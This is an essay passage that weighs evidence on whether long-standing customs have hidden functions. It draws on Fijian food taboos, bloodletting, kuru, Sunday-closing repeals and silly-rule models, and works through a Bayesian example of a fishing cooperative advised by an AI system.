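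A norm's age is good evidence of a hidden function only if useless and harmful norms would probably have disappeared by now. That likelihood varies a great deal between kinds of norms.

### Taboos that match the toxins

The Fijian food taboos are the best-documented case of a population ending up with mostly the right norms. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where the main danger is ciguatera, a poison produced by a microscopic organism on coral reefs. It builds up in large predatory fish and causes vomiting, joint pain and a confusion of hot and cold. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% remembered being poisoned at least once. Villagers can't tell a toxic fish from a safe one, and most fish of the dangerous species are safe.

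The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. At least 87% treated the three most toxic fish on the list (moray eel, barracuda and rock cod) as taboo during pregnancy, and about as many avoided sharks and sea turtles, which are moderately toxic. Fewer than 5% avoided staples such as yams and cassava. The table lists the foods with the clearest change between pregnancy and breastfeeding.

| Food | Toxic? | Taboo in pregnancy | Taboo while breastfeeding |
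|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle | Moderately | 90% | 30% |
| Shark | Moderately | 87% | 52% |
| Octopus | No | 37% | 13% |
| Porcupine fish | Safe if the cook is skilled | 20% | 7% |
| Freshwater eel | No | 19% | 5% |

Breastfeeding women need more food, and the taboos they relaxed most were on the less dangerous species. Henrich and Henrich think a useful set of taboos would look like this, though they admit they came up with the explanation after seeing the data.

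Women's risk of fish poisoning was 7% a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. Nausea puts many women off all fish in early pregnancy, so the last 28 weeks are a fairer comparison. The risk then was 4.8%, about 30% below that in ordinary adult life.

The average woman spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explain the whole difference in risk, they prevented about one poisoning for every four women over a lifetime, far too few for any woman to notice. About two-thirds of mothers could name a case in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but they mostly retold the same few stories. A woman who relied on those stories alone would have kept eating rock cod, shark and red snapper.

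The taboos also rule out a lot of good food. The taboo species made up 17.3% of the weight of spear-fishing catches measured on 12 Saturdays over a year (Henrich and Henrich 2010, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*).

The study's main weakness is that almost every woman kept the most important taboos, which left almost nobody to compare them with. The poisoning rates also come from memory, and women may have had other reasons for eating less of the risky fish in those years. But breastfeeding women had the lowest rate of poisoning even though they reported craving fish.

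The same mothers also had taboos that seem to do nothing. Henrich and Henrich suspect that some women avoided freshwater eels because the eels look like moray eels, and octopus because it is hard to classify. When asked, 44% of villagers classed squid and octopus as fish, and 39% put them with the other animals. The women who avoided freshwater eels also agreed less with their neighbors about the other foods, as one would expect if they had heard conflicting advice and filled the gaps by analogy.

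On Yasawa, every food on the list that nearly everyone avoided in pregnancy was toxic, and the foods that a minority avoided were mostly harmless. Agreement within a group may be worth checking elsewhere too. But it doesn't prove that a taboo is useful, because people are quick to suspect meat, and a whole society can end up avoiding a harmless kind. We also can't use the list to estimate what share of all taboos are useful, because the researchers deliberately included toxic species.

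### Improvement without understanding

Nobody watched the Fijian taboos develop, but Derex and colleagues watched a similar process in an experiment cited in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. They asked French students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-meter track by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

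Over 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 to 146 meters an hour, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores on a ten-question test of how the wheel works barely changed, from 4.6 for the first students in each chain to 4.5 for the last.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights sit from the axle and where the wheel's center of mass is at the start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered only one of these factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better than other students did and the other factor worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. Similarly, once somebody has found one plausible function for a norm, people could easily stop looking for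 others.

The students had a big advantage over most communities because they learned the exact result of every try within seconds. Researchers also disagree about how broadly the finding applies. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role* cites another experiment with the same set-up in which understanding helped people improve the wheel, and *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a continuing dispute over whether technology can accumulate without understanding. Understanding could well speed up improvement without being necessary for it.

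Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from Hadza bow-makers, who only partly understand how a bow works. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Robert Boyd, interviewed 64 of them, aged 15 to 77. They asked the men to predict, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat farther from the bow. Older men did no better than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than improve performance.

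If skilled bow-makers can't explain parts of a bow that matter, people will often fail to explain both useful and useless norms. The likelihood ratio for "nobody could explain it" is therefore close to 1, and asking the oldest person in the village may not help much either. But the bow-makers did understand some of the trade-offs, presumably including some they could see when they shot. If a norm had an effect that showed up in a day or two, somebody would probably have noticed it. So the lack of an explanation is fair evidence against a quick and visible function, but poor evidence against a slow one.

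### Harmful customs that last

For centuries, European doctors treated many illnesses by draining blood. Helena Miton, who has studied why, calls this "an inefficient, even dangerous practice" in *Talk by Helena Miton*. Bloodletting helps with a few rare conditions, such as iron overload, but it weakened most of the people who received it.

*Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) considers three explanations for bloodletting's popularity: it worked, prestigious physicians defended it, or people find the idea appealing. The researchers searched a large collection of ethnographies and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, which used it in different ways and for different complaints. Neither medical benefit nor the prestige of Western doctors could fully account for that. They then had Americans pass stories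 from person to person, as in the game of telephone. Stories about bloodletting lasted longer than stories about some other treatments, and a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting.

Bloodletting is a good reason not to treat a practice's appearance in unrelated cultures as strong evidence for it, as many people would. The cultures that arrived at bloodletting did not agree on what it was for.

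A custom can kill people without their finding out. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea ate their dead relatives at funeral feasts, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease, mostly among women and children, who ate the brain. The Fore blamed sorcerers for the disease. Doctors recorded more than 2,700 cases from 1957 onward. Australian officials suppressed the feasts in the 1950s, but people kept dying of kuru into the 2000s because it can take over 50 years to appear. The Fore had probably taken up the feasts only around the start of the twentieth century, so the custom had lasted about 50 years. Its survival for that long was little evidence that it was safe, because the harm could take just as long to appear.

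In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many harmful customs and objected to his colleagues' assumption that any lasting custom must be good for the people who keep it. One of his cases is Tasmania, where people stopped eating fish and making bone tools more than 3,000 years ago and did not resume either before Europeans arrived. Archaeologists still argue about whether giving up fish was a mistake, since hunting seals and gathering shellfish may have been a better use of people's time. Edgerton's argument doesn't depend on this case, because a society can survive with many bad customs as long as their combined harm isn't enough to destroy it.

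### People who only follow precedent

Lawyers have a version of this dispute. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, argued that each person's stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on what past generations have accumulated. According to Vermeule's *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, some legal scholars apply this argument to courts and hold that judges should work out what a constitution means from tradition and precedent.

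Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, objects that people who just follow a precedent add no new information. If a hundred judges follow a ruling because earlier judges did, only the first judge's opinion is evidence that the ruling is right. In *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* (2009), Vermeule calls this "epistemic free-riding" and argues that it can make a large group judge worse than a small one. In a post quoted in *Vermeule’s Hayek* (Man Without Qualities, 2008), he suggests that a panel of three judges might get the law right more often than a full appeals court, since three people can easily see who isn't thinking.

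Ius & Iustitium's *True and false humility* (2020) gives an example from the US Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented from an abortion ruling in 2016. Four years later he followed that ruling because it was now precedent, and he quoted Burke to explain why. It would be a mistake to count his second vote as another judgment that the ruling was correct, because he still thought it was wrong.

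The objection makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose a generation that tests a norm is 1.5 times as likely to keep it if it is useful as if it is useless. If ten generations each test the norm independently, the likelihood ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58. That would raise the odds that the norm is useful from 1:7 to 58:7, a probability of 89%. If one generation tests an equally old norm and the other nine copy it, the ratio is still 1.5 and the probability is only 18%.

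Vermeule's objection is weaker against norms than against court rulings. When people copy successful people, results affect which norms survive, even if nobody judges the norms themselves. The objection applies in full to norms only where people copy without regard to results.

In Henrich and Henrich's theory, if daughters learned only from their mothers, mistakes would build up and the taboos would drift away from the toxic species, unless the harm was severe enough to remove the families who got it wrong. A few learners who copy more successful women outside the family are enough to prevent the drift. On Yasawa, 77% of women learned taboos from their mothers. In two of the villages, 23% also named "wise women", whom their neighbors respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. In the third village nobody did. A luxury resort had opened there in 1992 and employed about three-quarters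 of the adults, and Henrich and Henrich suggest that business success may have replaced traditional knowledge as a source of prestige. If so, they expect that village's taboos to drift over the next few generations. The old taboos might remain in place there long after the learning that kept them accurate had stopped.

### Signs to check

Since age is such uneven evidence, it helps to look for facts that would be likelier if the norm had a function.

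A norm that protects people from a hazard should be more common, or stricter, where the hazard is worse. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* found that farming communities were more likely than fishing communities to link their pregnancy food taboos to a fear of big babies or difficult births, and mostly blamed starchy foods. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis, found that across cultures, farmers' taboos are often meant to prevent difficult births, while foragers' mostly are not. The !Kung of southern Africa and the Hadza have no pregnancy food taboos. We would expect this pattern if farm diets made births harder and the taboos were a response. Finding out whether avoiding the foods helps would require a comparison of actual births.

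Groups with the same norm may also have inherited it from the same ancestors. In the 1930s, an anthropologist at the opposite end of Fiji from Yasawa recorded pregnancy taboos on moray eels and sea turtles, in nearly the same words that women on Yasawa use today. The taboos must be old and stable, but the two places share a tradition, so they did not discover the taboos independently.

Similar taboos can have opposite effects in different places. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* describes Indonesian fishing households where mothers kept fish from infants and young children because they believed it caused allergies and upset stomachs. Fish is among the most nourishing foods those families have, so the taboo could easily harm the children. An advisor reasoning by analogy from Fiji would wrongly conclude that it protects them.

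A norm is most likely to have a hidden function when its effect is too small for one family to notice but large enough to change how well many families do, as with the Fijian taboos. If an effect is quick and obvious, people will know about it, so it won't be hidden. If it takes 50 years to appear, like kuru, or builds up as slowly as the cyanide damage from manioc, copying successful people will hardly ever pick it out.

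People's own accounts of feedback are less reliable than they sound. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that some women in South Africa's Eastern Cape believed they had seen the effects of mothers breaking food taboos. They blamed children's ringworm and weak immune systems on fish, potatoes and peaches eaten during pregnancy, but no study has established any such link.

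It matters whom a norm burdens, because a useless norm is most likely to disappear when those people can drop it. On Yasawa, women give up a good part of the catch, and the taboos are taught mostly by women. *Food taboos* describes a different arrangement in Papua New Guinea, where some groups try to keep certain foods for themselves. Among the Onabasulu and their neighbors, women may not eat fresh meat, juicy bananas or any red fruit of the forest. Rules like these could last for centuries without doing the women any good, because the people who benefit from them have no reason to change them.

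Finally, changes in the environment since a norm spread usually lower the chance that it still works, but not always. Henrich and Henrich expect ciguatera to become more common as warming seas bleach coral reefs, which would make the Fijian taboos more useful.

### Why has nobody dropped it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a similar test for drugs and other interventions meant to improve on evolution's work in the human body. They ask why people haven't already evolved to have the improvement, and they accept three kinds of answer. They were writing about biology, so the question and answers below are adapted to norms. The adapted question is why people have not already dropped a norm if dropping it would make them better off.

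- *Changed tradeoffs.* Human bodies store fat against famines that rarely come in rich countries. In the same way, a norm may have suited conditions that no longer exist.
- *Value discordance.* Evolution favors whatever leaves the most descendants, while people also want other things, which is why they use contraception. A norm may help a group last, or help its leaders, at the expense of what most members want.
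- *Evolutionary restrictions.* No animal could evolve a titanium skeleton, and evolution can get stuck on a design that no small change would improve. People can get stuck with a norm too. No family could safely give up foot-binding alone, for instance, while other families still expected it of a bride.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, give a technological example of getting stuck on an early success. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but electric cars largely disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that getting stuck is more likely when everyone is in close contact, because an early success spreads before anyone has had time to improve the alternatives.

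If none of the three answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that the change has an important effect nobody has understood. If one fits, that worry goes away, but they warn that evolution can have more than one reason for not making the change. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) compares the test to Chesterton's fence and uses sleep as an example. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also does other things that scientists understand poorly, so taking a drug to sleep less may not be safe. Likewise, someone who shows that a norm's original purpose is obsolete has dealt with only one of its possible functions.

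The test deserves less weight for norms than for bodies, because natural selection has worked on the human body for hundreds of thousands of years, while many norms are only a few generations old. When the question has no good answer for a norm, that is a reason to investigate further, not to assume the norm must be useful.

### A fishing cooperative

In an invented example, a fishing cooperative keeps its boats ashore for two days after each new moon, and no member knows why. The manager asks an AI advisor how to raise the catch. The advisor calculates that the cooperative loses about 25 days of fishing a year to the custom and recommends ending it.

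The manager's best available starting point is a set of similar cases. Suppose that people along this coast have looked into eight other old fishing customs and found that one had a use nobody had known about. That gives starting odds of 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. Because all eight customs were old, these odds already reflect survival, and the manager shouldn't count this custom's age as further evidence.

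The manager then spends an afternoon on the telephone and writes down what each sign suggests.

| Sign | What the manager finds | How many times likelier if the custom has a function |
|---|---|---|
| Variation that tracks a hazard | Two other cooperatives on the same reef keep the same days, and one that fishes in deep water does not | 3 |
| Feedback | Crews know each day's catch, but nobody could have traced a poor year to a missed rest day | 1 |
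| Who bears the cost | The boat owners lose the fishing days, and they could vote to end the custom at any annual meeting | 2 |
| Changed surroundings | Engines, lights and radios have replaced sails and lanterns, so a reason to do with dark nights may be out of date | ½ |

The two neighboring cooperatives probably got the custom from the same grandparents, so the manager counts them as one piece of evidence. Multiplying the last column gives 3 × 1 × 2 × ½ = 3. This raises the odds of a hidden function from 1:7 to 3:7, which is a probability of 30%.

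The multiplication is valid only if the signs are separate pieces of evidence, and the figures in the last column are guesses. A more skeptical manager might get a total of 1.5, which gives 18%, and a more cautious one might get 6, which gives 46%. The starting odds matter as much. If two of the eight customs had turned out to be useful, the odds would have started at 1 to 3 and ended at even, or 50%.

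These estimates are all well above zero, but the advisor's calculation left out the possibility of a hidden function, which amounts to putting the chance at zero.

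## Looking for the function before recommending removal

The manager of the fishing cooperative has put the chance that the two rest days have a hidden function at about 30%. The next step is to look for that function, starting with the quickest methods. The manager can ask people what happens when someone breaks the norm, list outcomes that the stated goal leaves out, compare groups that keep the norm with groups that don't, find places that have already dropped it, and then test whichever explanation looks most likely. The conversations might take an afternoon, while a test might take a year.

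### Ask what happens when someone breaks the norm

When asked why they keep a custom, people tend to answer that it is the custom. Asking about the last time somebody broke it is more useful. A nurse who can't say why a colleague has to check certain doses may still remember a short-staffed night when nobody did the check, and what went wrong or nearly did.

The manager also needs to count the trips that broke the custom without losing nets. Suppose the crews recall two boats that went out just after a new moon and lost their nets. If boats have broken the custom 40 times, that is one loss in 20 trips. If boats lose nets just as often on other days of the month, the two losses are no evidence that the rest days protect nets.

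People who don't follow the norm may know more about its effects. In San Francisco, people outside the departments that wrote the reports used the ones that the supervisors saved. The cooperative could ask fish buyers, net menders and the crews' families, as well as anyone who has quit or refused to keep the custom.

Sometimes the only answer is that the neighbors would be angry. Leibo and colleagues point out that people may not know why they follow or enforce an implicit norm. Anger does not show that the norm has any practical effect, but the manager should still record the anger, because some norms may be useful mainly as something for people to enforce.

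### List the other outcomes before looking at the data

An advisor told to increase a fishery's catch has no reason to examine anything else, so somebody has to list what else the norm of rest days might affect. The list might include injuries, damaged nets, fuel, the size of the fish, how many carry eggs, and quarrels between crews.

It is best to write this list before looking at any figures. If the manager checks 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to depend on the custom. A difference the manager had reason to expect is much better evidence than one found in a long list.

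### Places that dropped the norm: Sunday closing

Groups with and without a norm usually differ in other ways. The deep-water cooperative has no rest days, but it also has bigger boats and catches different fish. Places that dropped the norm allow a better comparison, because each can be compared with its own past.

The repeal of American Sunday-closing laws shows how to look for a norm's function before recommending its removal. These "blue laws" banned most shopping and much other business on Sundays, and many of their details looked absurd. In Arkansas, a shop could sell film and flashbulbs but not cameras, and some counties in New Jersey allowed shops to sell disposable diapers but not washable ones. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld such laws in general, but said that courts could strike one down if its distinctions were irrelevant to the state's objective. Over the following decades,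 courts and legislatures repealed most of them.

In *The Church vs. the Mall* (2006, final version 2008), Gruber and Hungerman used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how repeal affected church attendance. Suppose attendance falls from 60% to 52% in a state that repeals its law, and from 58% to 55% in states that keep theirs. Attendance would probably have fallen by about three points anyway, so the method attributes the other five to the repeal. This works only if attendance would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the repeal.

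The two economists found 16 states with a clear, statewide repeal that they could date. They measured church attendance with surveys of 11,720 Catholics and Protestants between 1973 and 1998. Ten of the states changed their laws in that period, and the other six were the comparison group. The survey scored attendance from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week), and the average was about 4.4.

Repeal lowered the score by 0.21 points, about a third of the gap between women and men. The share of people who attended weekly fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the share who never went hardly changed, so people seem to have gone less often instead of giving up church. Church spending per member fell by about 6%. Religious donations fell by about $109 a year per household, a quarter of the average. However, the donation data covered only three repeals, and the result is statistically significant under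 only one of the two methods used to calculate the margin of error.

Gruber and Hungerman then tested whether the result held up. When they allowed each state its own trend, the effect on attendance grew. They also looked for a drop in the two years before each repeal, which would have suggested that declining religion caused the repeals, and found none. Membership of church groups fell, but membership of sports clubs, fraternal orders and similar groups did not, so people weren't simply withdrawing from all group activities.

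#### Effects on drinking, voting and deaths

The study's most surprising result concerns heavy drinking, which few people would have linked to shopping hours. A separate survey followed people aged 14 to 21 in 1979 and recorded whether they attended church that year. After repeal, heavy drinking (six or more drinks at one sitting in the past month) rose by 5.5 percentage points among churchgoers relative to people who never went, closing about half of the gap between the two groups. Marijuana use among churchgoers rose by about 11 points relative to the same group.

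These figures describe a change in one group relative to another. Across the whole sample, heavy drinking rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Churchgoers made up about 80% of the sample, so combining the overall and relative figures would imply that heavy drinking rose by 2.6 points among churchgoers and fell by 2.9 among everyone else. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different statistical models. Still, it is hard to see why opening the shops would make people who never went to church drink less. David Laband, an economist who wrote a book on blue laws, accepted the fall in attendance but was skeptical about the drinking and drug findings, telling Liberty's *Say Again* that "some of it does not add up to me."

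Other papers have studied the same repeals. *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* (Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman) found that voter turnout fell by about one percentage point after repeal. *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023) estimated that repeal added two deaths per 100,000 middle-aged people a year from suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease. The Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair* puts that increase at about 4% of the average rate for the age group.

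One rival explanation is that repeal made alcohol easier to buy, but Giles and colleagues point out that the laws they studied covered commerce in general, and that separate laws often governed Sunday alcohol sales. Busier shops might also have changed the local economy, but earlier research had found that the economy affects death rates mostly among people aged 20 to 44, whereas repeal had much larger effects among those aged 45 to 64. However, the estimates of churchgoing among middle-aged people are imprecise, and the fall in their weekly attendance could be due to chance.

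Repeal gave people more freedom to work and shop, and the studies did not weigh that against the harm, so they don't establish that the states should have kept their laws. Gruber and Hungerman leave open whether the harm would justify restricting commerce. The repeals do show that a law with ridiculous details can have real effects, and that a reformer counting retail sales would not have looked for most of them.

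The fishing manager can only partly copy the method. If one cooperative along the coast dropped the rest days a few years ago, the manager can compare how its catches changed with how catches changed at cooperatives that kept the rest days. With a single case, though, a run of bad weather or a broken engine could easily hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

### Norms that are useful because people enforce them

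The search so far covers only benefits that come from a norm's content, as with a taboo on toxic fish. Some researchers argue that a norm can help a group even when its content does nothing, because of what people learn by watching each other enforce it.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance gives nobody else a direct material benefit. They stress that such rules aren't silly to the people who follow them.

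Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they killed most of their game with a shotgun. One man made his arrows much longer and gave them bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialize with the rest of the village. An advisor trying to make arrow-making more efficient would recommend dropping most of these practices, and anyone who followed the advice might be mocked and isolated as he was.

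#### How a silly rule could help

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a group whose members meet in pairs. In each meeting, an outsider can break a rule at one member's expense while the other looks on. The outsider obeys if the onlooker is someone who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. When the rule is silly, the potential victim gains and loses nothing. Punishers signal that they are punishers in every meeting, which slightly reduces their payoff. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers.

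Nobody knows the share of punishers, so each member estimates it from experience. Suppose a member starts with an estimate of 60%, backed by evidence equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers the estimate to 30 ÷ 51, or 59%. If a shock weakens the evidence to the equivalent of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, the estimate is still 60%, but meeting one more non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%. Members could then abandon a group that was worth staying in.

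Silly rules help because they let people learn, without risking anything important, who punishes violations. In the model, they add meetings without replacing the important ones, so when nine in ten meetings involve a silly rule, a member sees ten times as many onlookers as a member of a group with only important rules.

The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members. When 60% of members were punishers but a shock had made everyone less sure of that share, about 75% of the groups whose rules were nine-tenths silly survived the whole period shown, with around 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which helped members because they were better off leaving. But when members were already confident about the share of punishers, silly rules were only a burden,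 and groups with many of them collapsed more often unless members could show they were punishers with very little effort.

#### The berry simulation

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached a similar result in another way in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They put artificial agents, eight at a time from a population of 12, into a small two-dimensional world where each berry was worth four points. One color of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, the value of every berry it ate from then on fell to one point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of working out which one had poisoned it.

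An agent could also fire a beam, losing 20 points itself while its target lost 35. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw that agent change color, and an agent that hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points. Some populations had no taboo, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had that taboo plus another on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, and none of them needed to know that it was harmful. Populations with an extra, useless taboo on a harmless berry learned faster and for a time earned the most points. They saw more violations early on, so they had more practice at punishing, which carried over to the poisonous berry. Once the group punished reliably, agents learned to leave both berries alone.

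The advantage was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and the useless taboo brought a clear gain only in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The gain in the sixth was no longer statistically significant after correction for making ten comparisons. Each punishment also reduced the group's total score by 20 points.

How far this applies to people is doubtful. The experimenters chose the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the simulation cannot show why people would punish anyone or why silly rules arose. Köster and colleagues also say that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society. The agents started out unable to walk in a straight line, whereas adults in an old village already know how to show disapproval. If the effect exists among people, it probably matters most for children, newcomers and new groups.

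#### What this means for a search

To find the function of a silly rule, the manager would have to ask whether people use it to judge each other, for instance whether crews stop trusting a captain to share the catch after the captain goes out on a rest day. Looking only at what happens when people follow the rule would not reveal its function.

Comparing the rules of different groups also helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ between groups only when there is a reason, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. If one village bans red hats and the next bans blue ones, the color can't matter much, though it may still matter that each village has a rule about hats.

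In these models, having many silly rules that are easy to follow helps, because then no single one is essential. Two fishing days a month is a lot to give up to learn whom to trust, and a rule about how to paint the boats might work as well. The greater danger is an advisor that lists every rule with no direct benefit and recommends dropping all of them at once.

### Functions that somebody made up

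A person who looks hard enough can find a function for almost anything. In 1966 the anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that India's ban on killing cattle, which many outsiders considered wasteful, made economic sense. Cows give birth to the oxen that pull plows, and their dung is used as fertilizer and cooking fuel. Harris also argued that the ban protected hungry families from the temptation to eat their cattle during a drought, which would have left them unable to plow when the rains came back.

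The economist Alan Heston replied in 1971 that India could breed enough oxen from far fewer, better-fed cows. Diener, Nonini and Robkin (1978) contrast political appropriation with ecological adaptation as explanations for the origin of the cattle complex in *The dialectics of the sacred cow*. Korom objects in *Holy Cow! The Apotheosis of Zebu* that Harris reduced the cow's symbolism in Hinduism to material terms. Harris applied the same approach to culture in general, and critics found it too simple, according to the University of Alabama's *Cultural Materialism*.

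Harris did have some evidence. In Kerala, where farmers had less use for oxen, male calves died more often than female ones, while in northern states, where oxen did the plowing, males outnumbered females. Farmers were apparently neglecting the calves they didn't need. This shows that they managed their herds sensibly, but it is a problem for the theory that the ban itself was useful, even if the cattle were, because farmers were getting rid of unwanted animals in spite of it.

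The idea that Naskapi hunters used cracked caribou bones to randomize their hunting has a similar history. The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed it in 1957, drawing on descriptions by the anthropologist Frank Speck. Moore had no figures comparing hunts guided by the bones with hunts that weren't. In 1983 Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez argued that the theory did not fit what anthropologists knew about the Naskapi.

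There are several reasons to doubt the theory. In Speck's account, a hunter often dreamed about game first and then heated the bone to make sense of the dream. Someone who reads the cracks with a dream in mind is not choosing at random. The cracks themselves may not be random either, since diviners in ancient China carved hollows into their bones to control where cracks would form. Caribou also migrate over hundreds of miles for reasons unrelated to hunters, so avoiding last week's hunting ground may matter less than the theory assumes. Even a hunter who needs to be unpredictable should go more often to places where caribou are common, and the cracks would not make him do that.

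All this makes the story weak support for keeping any other unexplained custom, however often people repeat it, but the bones may still have been useful.

#### Turning a story into a test

The Sunday-closing research differs from these stories mainly in that its results could have contradicted the proposed explanation. If repeal affected drinking by reducing churchgoing, it should have changed the drinking habits of churchgoers but not of other people, and it should not have affected sports clubs. Gruber and Hungerman checked both predictions.

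If Harris's theory is right, districts that strictly enforced the ban should have had more oxen left after a drought than similar districts that did not. If Moore's is right, hunters who followed the bones should have found more caribou than hunters who relied on memory. Neither proposal included such a comparison. An easier test of Moore's idea would be to heat 50 shoulder blades in the traditional way and see whether the cracks point in all directions.

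A good test of an explanation uses evidence other than the facts that suggested it, since any explanation will fit those. It should also check for something that a rival explanation would not predict. And it should show that the norm produces the benefit, since people might have got it anyway. When nobody can test a mechanism in the field, a simulation can help if someone checks it against real measurements, as Lansing and Kremer did for Bali's rice terraces.

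### What an AI advisor can add to the search

AI advisors could make much of this work easier. A manager can't read every account of fishing customs in the Pacific, but a language model can read thousands, including some in languages the manager doesn't know, and list communities that rest, or used to rest, after a new moon. Tools like STARA already search legal codes for particular kinds of provision. Similar tools could look for past repeals and their dates, which Gruber and Hungerman put a good deal of work into collecting.

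Other methods go further than searching. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that machine learning can now measure how ideas and meanings are related across whole societies. They also warn that as AI systems take a greater part in culture, their measurements become a worse guide to where culture is heading. This makes older records especially valuable for a search like the manager's, because they describe communities that had not yet asked an AI system what to do. Köster and colleagues hope that simulations with learning agents will one day be realistic enough to test policies in advance, but their simulated world of berries is still far from that realistic.

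An AI advisor can also suggest mechanisms the manager would not have thought of. For the rest days, it might point out that some reef fish gather to spawn around the new moon, so staying ashore could protect them while they breed. This suggestion is valuable because the manager can check it. If it is right, fish caught on those two days should carry ripe eggs more often than fish caught at other times.

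A model can write an equally fluent explanation for a norm that does nothing. Suppose it would produce a convincing explanation for 95% of useful norms and 90% of useless ones. A convincing explanation is then only 1.06 times as likely for a useful norm as for a useless one. It would raise the manager's estimate of the probability that the norm is useful from 30% to 31%, though the manager would probably feel much surer.

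The manager can quickly check for this by opening a new conversation and asking the advisor to explain why a cooperative rests for two days after each *full* moon, or why it goes out only on those days. If the answers are just as persuasive, the original explanation deserves hardly any weight until someone tests it.

Searching the literature has a related problem, because many texts may repeat one source. An AI search for evidence that divination helps hunters would find the Naskapi story in many books and articles, but a large share of them rely on Moore's paper, directly or through someone who cited it. The manager should ask the advisor to trace each claim to whoever observed it, and then read that person's account.

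There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems do this kind of investigation. The AI agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied were better at proposing ideas than at testing them. This suggests using an advisor mainly to find records and propose explanations, while people who know the reef decide what counts as a fair test. The agents' relative strengths may change quickly as models improve.

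### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the manager does all of this. The crews remember no accidents that the rest days would have prevented. Injuries, fuel and nets show no pattern. A cooperative farther along the coast dropped the custom five years ago, and its catches have held steady. For three months, one boat takes a small sample of fish on the rest days, and those fish carry no more eggs than fish caught on other days.

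How strongly a failed search suggests that the custom has no function depends on how good the search was. Suppose that 30 out of 100 customs like this one have a hidden function, and that a search like this would find a real function 60% of the time. It would find 18 of the 30 functions and miss 12. It would also find nothing for the 70 customs that have no function. So 12 of the 82 customs for which it finds nothing, or about 15%, would have a function.

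The odds formula gives the same answer. The odds start at 3 to 7. A search that finds nothing is 0.4 times as likely if there is a function, so the odds fall to 1.2 to 7. The quality of the search makes a large difference to the result:

| Chance that the search would find a real function | Chance of a hidden function after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

The manager can get a rough idea of the first figure by trying the same search on customs whose functions are already known, with the explanations removed from the material. If the search recovers six out of ten, 60% is a reasonable guess. Famous cases, such as treating maize with lime to prevent pellagra, won't work for an AI advisor because it can recall the function from its training, which would make it seem much better at searching than it is.

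A second search helps only if it could find something the first would have missed. If it is independent of the first and just as good, the chance falls from 15% to about 6%. Asking the same advisor to read the same archives again would barely change that chance.

Searches also produce false alarms. If this search found a convincing function for 20% of useless customs, it would wrongly count 14 of the 70 as functional, in addition to the 18 it correctly identifies. A custom would then have a 56% chance of having a function after a positive result and about an 18% chance after a negative one, compared with 15% if there were no false alarms.

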